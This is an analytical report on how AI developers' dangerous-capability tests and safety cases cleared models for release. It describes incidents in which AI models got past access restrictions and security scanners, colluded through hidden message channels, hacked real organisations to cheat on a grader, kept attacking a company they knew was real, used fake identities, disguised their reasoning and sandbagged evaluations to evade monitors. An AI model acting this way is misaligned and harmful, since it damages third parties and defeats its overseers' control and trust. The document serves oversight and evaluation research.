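OpenAI's published evidence on o3 included four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI noted that o3 was close to saturating one. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain how these scores showed that the model was below the threshold, or what scores would have led it to a different conclusion. Critics objected that the results looked more like evidence for a dangerous ability than against one.

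One possible defence is that a model could beat experts on written questions and still be below the threshold, because knowing the answers is not the same as being able to guide a novice through laboratory work. The trial with 153 participants that CSIS cited supports this distinction. But if OpenAI was relying on it, the company needed to say so and to show where it thought the model would fail. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how close o3 was to the threshold, or even where the threshold was.

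In July 2025, three months after o3, ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology. The agent can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI turned on the safeguards for that level as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

This makes the earlier decision hard to judge. Because OpenAI did not claim to have measured a crossing in July, the change could reflect a more capable product, a more cautious company or safeguards that were now ready. The last possibility is the most relevant here, because if a company will classify a model as dangerous only once it has the safeguards to release it anyway, a below-threshold result partly reflects whether those safeguards are ready. The public record neither shows nor rules out that this happened with o3.

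To OpenAI's credit, it warned in advance that its models were approaching the threshold, then applied the safeguards without waiting for proof that a model had crossed it. Developers following an if-then policy should respond to a warning sign this way. The weak point was that, in between, OpenAI sold a model it considered close to the threshold without the protections required for models above it.

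### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

Google DeepMind argued in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind held that the model would need both stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do this, so showing that it lacked either would be enough.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a three-month review in which six outsiders spent about a day a week on the safety case. They could not determine whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deploying Gemini or had written it as exploratory research. Its flaws could have affected a release only if DeepMind relied on it.

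The reviewers found that DeepMind had left important terms undefined, including how bad a harm had to be to count as severe. They chose their own standard: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital, one of their counterexamples, does not meet it because the company lost less than $500 million. The CrowdStrike failure does, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone, so the reviewers still have the one counterexample they need.

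DeepMind also limited its claim to "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model or for what. Google has around 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail, so the phrase could cover a handful of researchers or some of the world's most widely used software. These two cases require very different amounts of evidence.

Another premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled at hiding what they do. DeepMind said it supported this premise with threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short analogy between an AI and an employee.

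The reviewers judged how strongly the test results supported each claim. They also developed three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for rejecting the original conclusion. Counter-cases are useful because a developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing.

How a developer scores its tests can matter as much as the argument built on them. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. That test was not part of the scheming argument, but the change is a good reason to be careful with any claim that a model lacks an ability when the claim depends on one published number.

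#### How long a pass lasts

According to the model card DeepMind published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of testing is also below the corresponding danger level. It sets the alert thresholds low enough to leave room for some progress. Still, this is about as direct an example of clearance as the published record offers, because a pass covers models that did not exist at the time of the test.

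The reviewers had a specific objection to this argument when it is applied to scheming. Some of the skills behind stealth and situational awareness also make an AI product more useful, so the developer is working to build the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would show that the argument no longer held.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft. The reviewers praised it for publishing its tests and for explaining its argument more explicitly than most developers do. That openness also allowed outsiders to find so many faults. The review appeared in April 2026, after Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, so it could influence only later decisions.

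### METR's October 2026 review

In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment (a model having goals that conflict with its developers' intentions) was low. Its argument relies on more than the models lacking dangerous capabilities. The report's eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many cases.

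Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

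In effect, METR found that an argument with several supports depended mostly on one, which Clymer and colleagues expected to fail as models improved. Anthropic itself lists two relevant weaknesses: its models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complained that Anthropic concedes objections like these at several points and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

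The October review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues used only the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. A right of veto could still make a reviewer more cautious, but METR's verdict was critical and shows little sign of caution.

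METR had far more access for its November review of the section on automated research, and it again agreed with Anthropic's overall estimate but disputed an important part of the case. It has now done this three times. This should reassure people about the models released so far, but less so about the process, because the reviewers keep having to supply reasons that Anthropic did not establish.

These reports also cover models that are never released to the public. The Next Web notes that Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. A finding of low risk for such a model supports its continued use inside the company, where it can help build the next model. Public release dates would not show whether the finding had sped up that work.

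### Whether a pass brought a release forward

Outside testers often have very little time. Mowshowitz notes that AISI had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6, and apparently only ten hours of manual testing for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo Research did not have enough time to reach a formal assessment of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's own staff were also "under time pressure" when they used Opus 4.6 to fix the software used to test it and to analyse the results. A misaligned model could have used that access to distort its scores. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but it warned that if schedules stayed tight, teams might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

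In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do before its release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit without developing more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Because the test had not ruled this ability out, METR based its judgment on the general trend in AI progress and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

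Older press reports describe similar pressure at OpenAI. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, while earlier testers had been given months. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It attributed the shorter testing times in 2025 to greater efficiency, including more automation. Automation can save time, but it helps least with the slow work of finding better ways to elicit an ability.

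None of this shows that passing a test made a release faster. If anything, the GPT-4o report suggests that the company chose the date first and fitted the testing around it, which would make a pass closer to a formality than a permission. Passes could still speed up development without any individual result changing a release date. A company whose last five models all passed may start planning its launches on the assumption that the next one will pass too, and then leave only a week for the test.

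The outside reviews came too late to affect the releases. METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 on 12 March, more than a month after the launch. Its review of the section on automated research followed on 8 May. When a company releases a model, it usually relies mainly on its own judgement of the evidence.

In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the broader charge that the company puts speed before safety. His reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists decisions that cost the company money, including strict biology filters and a delay to Mythos. The delay is the most relevant here because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks that could have forced it to wait. Companies therefore don't always release a model as soon as their rules permit. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were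 costly but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Amodei also argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. This may be true, but it gives the company a safety reason to keep up with its rivals. A team that believes in this strategy has another motive to accept a borderline pass, because a delay would seem to reduce the company's influence as well as its revenue.

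OpenAI's move from o3 to ChatGPT agent is the closest thing to a natural comparison. OpenAI released o3 as below the threshold and the agent as if it were above, and the visible difference was in the safeguards. We don't know whether the higher classification also delayed the agent, because OpenAI did not publish when it would otherwise have launched. The same information is missing in the other cases.

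Companies could, with little effort, write down a planned release date and planned safeguards before testing, and let an outside reviewer compare them with what happened. If models that passed were released earlier than planned, or with fewer protections, that would be direct evidence that companies treated passing as permission to do so. If release dates never changed, whatever the results, the tests would be neither speeding up releases nor stopping any.

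## Incidents with models that had already been tested

Developers test a model before most users try it, so later events can show where the tests went wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had got around restrictions or hacked real organisations. Such an incident reveals a missed capability, or a false negative in a dangerous-capability test, only if the developer had concluded that the model could not do what it then did. It is an unforeseen behaviour if the developer knew about the ability but did not expect the model to use it unprompted. It is a containment failure if, for example, the developer told the model to hack a practice target but left the practice area connected to the internet.

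### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited internal use of the model.

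In one case, the model found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already seen it and used the idea in a series of record-setting submissions.

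In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately for the problem it was meant to solve. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing. It told its user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, because a series of steps can lead to something nobody would approve even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

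OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention.

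These failures were unforeseen behaviour. OpenAI's account gives no capability rating for the model, so the failures cannot show that one was wrong. The tests that missed them were meant to catch unwanted actions. OpenAI concludes that developers should start with limited, monitored use. This is sensible, but it works only if the monitoring covers everywhere the model runs, and OpenAI had deliberately left the new safeguards off during the cybersecurity tests that led to its most serious incident.

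### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rates the company's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. A model is Critical if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

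To rule this out, OpenAI gave Sol a large computing budget and had it look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. Over several days, Sol found credible weaknesses and gained partial control in some cases, but never completed an attack. OpenAI concluded that Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing Sol and a research model of similar size on hacking exercises, with safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused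 by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the exercises. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed were among those 198.

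Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they believed that an automated grader would check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

#### Whether the tests missed a capability

Several outside experts thought the breach showed a Critical capability. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In its later technical report, OpenAI concludes that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which supports the critics because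 it is close to the wording of the threshold.

Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that a plain reading supports the critics but saw room for dispute, because the definition mentions attacks "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this case may not have been severe enough. That phrase applies to only one of the two ways a model can count as Critical, so the objection is not decisive.

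Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' hacking ability should not have surprised anyone, because independent tests had already shown that leading models could find unknown flaws in real software and take over simulated company networks. Sol, for example, had completed AISI's long simulated attack in seven of ten attempts. On this view, the surprise was that the models used this ability against a real company just to cheat on a benchmark.

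The best reason not to call the breach a false negative is that Sol, the model with the published rating, did little of the damage. The research model drove the attack. Sol agents copied small amounts of private data and reproduced one technique that other agents had discovered. Hundreds of agents also pooled their discoveries, so the breach is weak evidence of what Sol could do by itself.

The research model may well have been above the Critical threshold, but OpenAI has not published a rating for it, so there is no known below-threshold result that could be false. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update dated 6 August, OpenAI rated a new version of Sol as High in cybersecurity and left the original's rating unchanged.

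The breach is best classified as unforeseen behaviour combined with a failure of containment, since the models broke out of an area that OpenAI believed was sealed. OpenAI had some warning of both. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, and they decided the test could continue. On 9 July, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

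### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environment.

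The models were told to break into fictional targets, and they mostly mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional one and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real, but that did not make it stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. An internal research model broke into a third company and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

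These were failures of containment. The models used basic techniques well within their known abilities. Anthropic gives no capability rating for any of the incidents, and its policy still had no threshold for cyberattacks when the earliest ones happened in April. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the research model, but less so for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had recognized as real.

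Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August but did not name the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July, and reported that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

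The Meta incident also looks like a failure of containment, but there is little evidence. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's containment, its monitoring and how it decides to reduce safeguards for tests. The contractor Irregular supplied the environment for both Anthropic and Meta, so its mistakes may explain both companies' incidents.

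The table gives each model's cybersecurity rating at the time.

| Model | Rating and date | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | None disclosed | Unforeseen behaviour |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Hugging Face) | High, below Critical; 9 July 2026 | Unforeseen behaviour and failure of containment |
| OpenAI's research model (Hugging Face) | None disclosed | The same, and possibly a missed capability |
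| Claude Opus 4.7 | None given in Anthropic's account | Failure of containment, then unforeseen behaviour |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's research model | None given in Anthropic's account | Failure of containment |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | None disclosed | Probably failure of containment |

### Why the classification matters

The claim that passing a test makes people less careful depends on a test wrongly clearing a model, which did not clearly happen in any of these incidents. Sol had reached the High threshold, so OpenAI had added safeguards to the public version. The remedies also differ, because better elicitation might reveal a missed capability but would not have helped Anthropic or Meta, where somebody needed to check the network connection.

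An accurate capability result can still mislead people if they treat it as evidence about how a model will behave, and it can excuse a developer from preparing for bad behaviour. Nolan describes a dispute from February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. Critics accused the company of skipping the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability.

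The company left out a safeguard because it had not seen an ability, which is a fairly direct example of clearance. By July, OpenAI had models that worked independently for days. They were different models, so this does not prove the February finding wrong, but Johnson reasonably asked where the safeguards were now.

Beliefs about capability may also have affected the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness in its test environment "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". It evidently thought its models were less dangerous than they turned out to be, and so confined them less tightly. It does not say whether that belief came from test results.

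### Use inside the company

Tests made only before a public release would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI never intended to release it. They would also have come too late, because agents in OpenAI's training runs were leaving messages for one another by 12 May, two months before the breach.

Models inside a company often run without the protections that customers' versions have. After the breach, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked outside infrastructure during the hacking exercises. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and tools from OpenAI's public products. This is reassuring about the public products, but it means a test of them could have missed nearly all of the danger inside the company.

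Sometimes running the test is itself a dangerous use of the model. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, so large budgets can make a test riskier to run, even though they also make a low score more trustworthy.

OpenAI has promised to run alignment tests throughout a model's life, including on models it uses only internally. It also says the monitoring it has installed since the breach would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework and introducing safeguards earlier in development, after the breach and its own concerns about a later model, Astra.

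### What goes unreported

Companies largely control what the public learns about these incidents. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, and those dates excluded the early signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public. The investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they noted, and they stand by their conclusions. But they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

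Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed the break-in. Without that search, the public might never have heard about either break-in. Outsiders also reveal some incidents. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentions an AISI report that Anthropic's Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code.

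Cyberattacks are also easier to trace than many other harms, because they leave records on the victim's computers. If a test missed a model's ability to help with biological weapons, someone could use that help for a long time before anyone traced it to the model.

Models that pass their tests and cause no trouble don't produce incident reports, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often a pass is wrong. Anthropic's figure, which works out to about one run in 23,500, measures how often Claude broke into real systems during tests where it could have reached the internet, not how often tests miss a dangerous ability. To measure that, researchers would need to list every model that scored below a threshold and retest each one with the best methods developed since.

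## A test result that slowed development: OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was restricting work on its next model, Astra, because of a test result. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds for cybersecurity. It released Astra less than four weeks later, having decided by then that the model was above the threshold. This is the strongest known case of a developer holding back because of a dangerous-capability evaluation. However, OpenAI had admitted 17 days before the announcement that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which makes it hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the test.

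### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

As OpenAI restated the threshold, a model is Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI cited significant advances in programming and cybersecurity, along with experts' assessments, but published no scores.

The words "cannot rule out" make doubt count against the model. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model is above a threshold. A company that acts only once tests have shown the danger will release the model, but one that must first rule the danger out, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong, will not. The second rule also gives companies more reason to test carefully, because careless testing leaves doubts that delay release. Under the first rule, careless testing makes release easier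 because it finds less evidence of danger.

OpenAI's written rules did not clearly require the stricter approach. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the Safety Advisory Group to decide that a model is not High or Critical and "recommend no further action" if automated tests stay below preset scores. This is a "not shown" rule. But the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so the company had some basis for acting on a doubt.

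OpenAI gave Astra the benefit of the doubt in biology, though not in cybersecurity. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra fell short of the provisional Critical level on all four biological design tests, and concludes from this that OpenAI need not treat the model as Critical in biology. Three of the gaps were wide. For example, the best score on predicting how well bat coronaviruses would enter cells through different mammals' receptors was 0.45, against a level of 0.75. On the fourth test, which involved a virus used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 against a level of 0.600. OpenAI acknowledges that most of these levels were hard to set and that its tests give only a lower bound on ability.

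### The evidence for the final rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. The most convincing evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Working with up to 64 helper agents, Astra took 29 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and build a working attack. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra broke the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

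Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark with 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

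The outside evidence was more mixed. The security company Irregular set Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold also refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. A company looking for permission to proceed could have argued that Astra fell short of the threshold, but OpenAI treated the threshold as met.

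### What stopped and what continued

The table gives the sequence, using OpenAI's own accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the July breach | Paused runs in its research clusters in which leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | The breach |
| Between the breach and 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | The breach |
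| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use | The test result |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned training run on hold, along with many Astra and cybersecurity workloads | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run, but held back some smaller experimental ones | New security and safety requirements in place |
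| 3 September | Released Astra | Safeguards judged sufficient |

In its September account, OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the breach rather than to the test. OpenAI had also begun to slow down before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that earlier in the same week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

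According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the test result meant that work on Astra had to meet the company's strictest security standard. Some training and testing already met it and continued. The rest had to wait until engineers moved it to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

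This was less than the framework appears to require for a Critical model, which is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework contains no such standard, which weakens a possible reply from OpenAI that it had only a suspicion in August and had the safeguards by September. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI was therefore still deciding which safeguards would be adequate while it prepared to release the model.

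The large run restarted four days before OpenAI announced the final rating. OpenAI had already stopped some work while it was unsure whether Astra was above the threshold, and it seems to have stopped nothing more once it was sure.

### Why OpenAI could release it

New safeguards made the release possible. The new evidence had only worsened the rating, and the threshold was worded the same in September 2026 as in April 2025.

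OpenAI guarded against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering out dangerous answers, and at first restricting the most advanced cybersecurity features to vetted testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. Four outside companies looked for serious ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

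OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking something without being told to, as its models had done in July. It built a test from the hardest exercises behind the Hugging Face breach and added a tempting target in the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked that target in about 55% of runs, and Astra never did. In public use, a monitor reads Astra's written reasoning and actions and can pause or stop a task. Because the monitor does not approve each step in advance, some harm could happen before it intervenes.

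The outside testers' results were less reassuring. AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which Astra seemed to have been given internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its tactics included using fake identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the setting was a simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected the model's behaviour. Apollo Research, which had three days with the model, found that Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

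OpenAI was also relying on monitoring, although it had found Astra harder to monitor. When asked to disguise or restyle its written reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also disclosed that Astra could, when told to, deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI stressed that it found this by instructing the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, a low score from a model like this is weaker evidence than it used to be, which makes the next below-threshold result harder to trust.

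### Whether rivals slowed down

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. It published its Risk Report on 14 August and, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, held that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. At the start of September, as OpenAI prepared a restricted release, Anthropic launched updated versions of Fable and Mythos. The updates addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

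Anthropic had different models and different evidence, so its decision to carry on does not show that it was careless. It had also paused some evaluations that summer while it improved its monitoring (Fortune, 2026), but that was a response to its own break-ins. The leading companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, but Axios' coverage in August and early September mentions no rival that slowed a model because of what OpenAI had found.

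For a few weeks, OpenAI was in roughly the position Anthropic had described in February when it dropped its commitment to pause, with one developer holding back while others carried on. This is some evidence that a company can hold back despite competition, but weaker evidence that it could keep doing so. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* had questioned whether the pause would survive commercial pressure. The pause ended within weeks, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company would have waited six months if the safeguards had taken that long.

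### What staff have reported since

Some employees doubt that the restraint is enough. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Marks, companies carry on because they are under commercial pressure and worry about leaving the field to more careless rivals, even though nobody yet knows how to align these systems reliably.

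On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

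This testimony cannot substitute for a measurement, because "many" is not a proportion and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But these employees can see test results that the public cannot. If they are right, the more important decisions are now about whether to keep training and using these models internally.

### How much of the restraint came from the test

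OpenAI would presumably have paused training for two weeks even if Astra had scored well below the threshold in August, because the breach had already prompted the pause. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that the breach had started a wider shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely. OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom thought more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and dealing with a new government review process.

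The stricter security rules for Astra, the monitoring of all its tool use and the limits on its cybersecurity features are much easier to attribute to the test. They cost money and held up research, so the result had practical effects. It may also have delayed the launch; a White House official said OpenAI planned a delay. The company had set no public launch date, but any delay due to the finding lasted at most 27 days, the time between the announcement and the launch.

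The breach probably also affected how OpenAI read the result, since a company that has just had to apologise for a break-in has an unusually strong reason to take a worrying score seriously. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical in July, before the breach, though the different ratings may simply reflect that Astra was clearly more capable. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in 2025, there had been no comparable incident, and the public record shows added safeguards but no delay.

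Astra's result also fits the idea that companies treat a pass as permission. A company that restricts its work after a bad result has good reason to feel entitled to continue after a good one, and OpenAI did both with Astra, whose biology safeguards it left at the High level. A model that crossed a threshold in a quiet year, with a launch date already on record, would be stronger evidence of restraint.

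## Mathematical models of how rivals respond to lower perceived risk

OpenAI restricted work on Astra after a worrying test result, and its rivals mostly carried on. Nobody can observe what any of them would have done if the result had been reassuring. Economists and political scientists study questions like this with game theory. They write down what each competitor wants and knows, then look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no competitor could do better by changing only its own.

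These models show what would follow if companies had the aims and knowledge that the models assume. They cannot prove that real companies behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied how people actually play in a simulated race. The main models also assume that competitors know how dangerous the technology is, so they leave out tests that can be wrong. Treating a below-threshold result as a drop in the danger competitors perceive is therefore an inference from the models.

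### Racing, pacing and a moving threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and one, which neither firm controls. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle, so it rises continuously, unlike a threshold in a company's policy.

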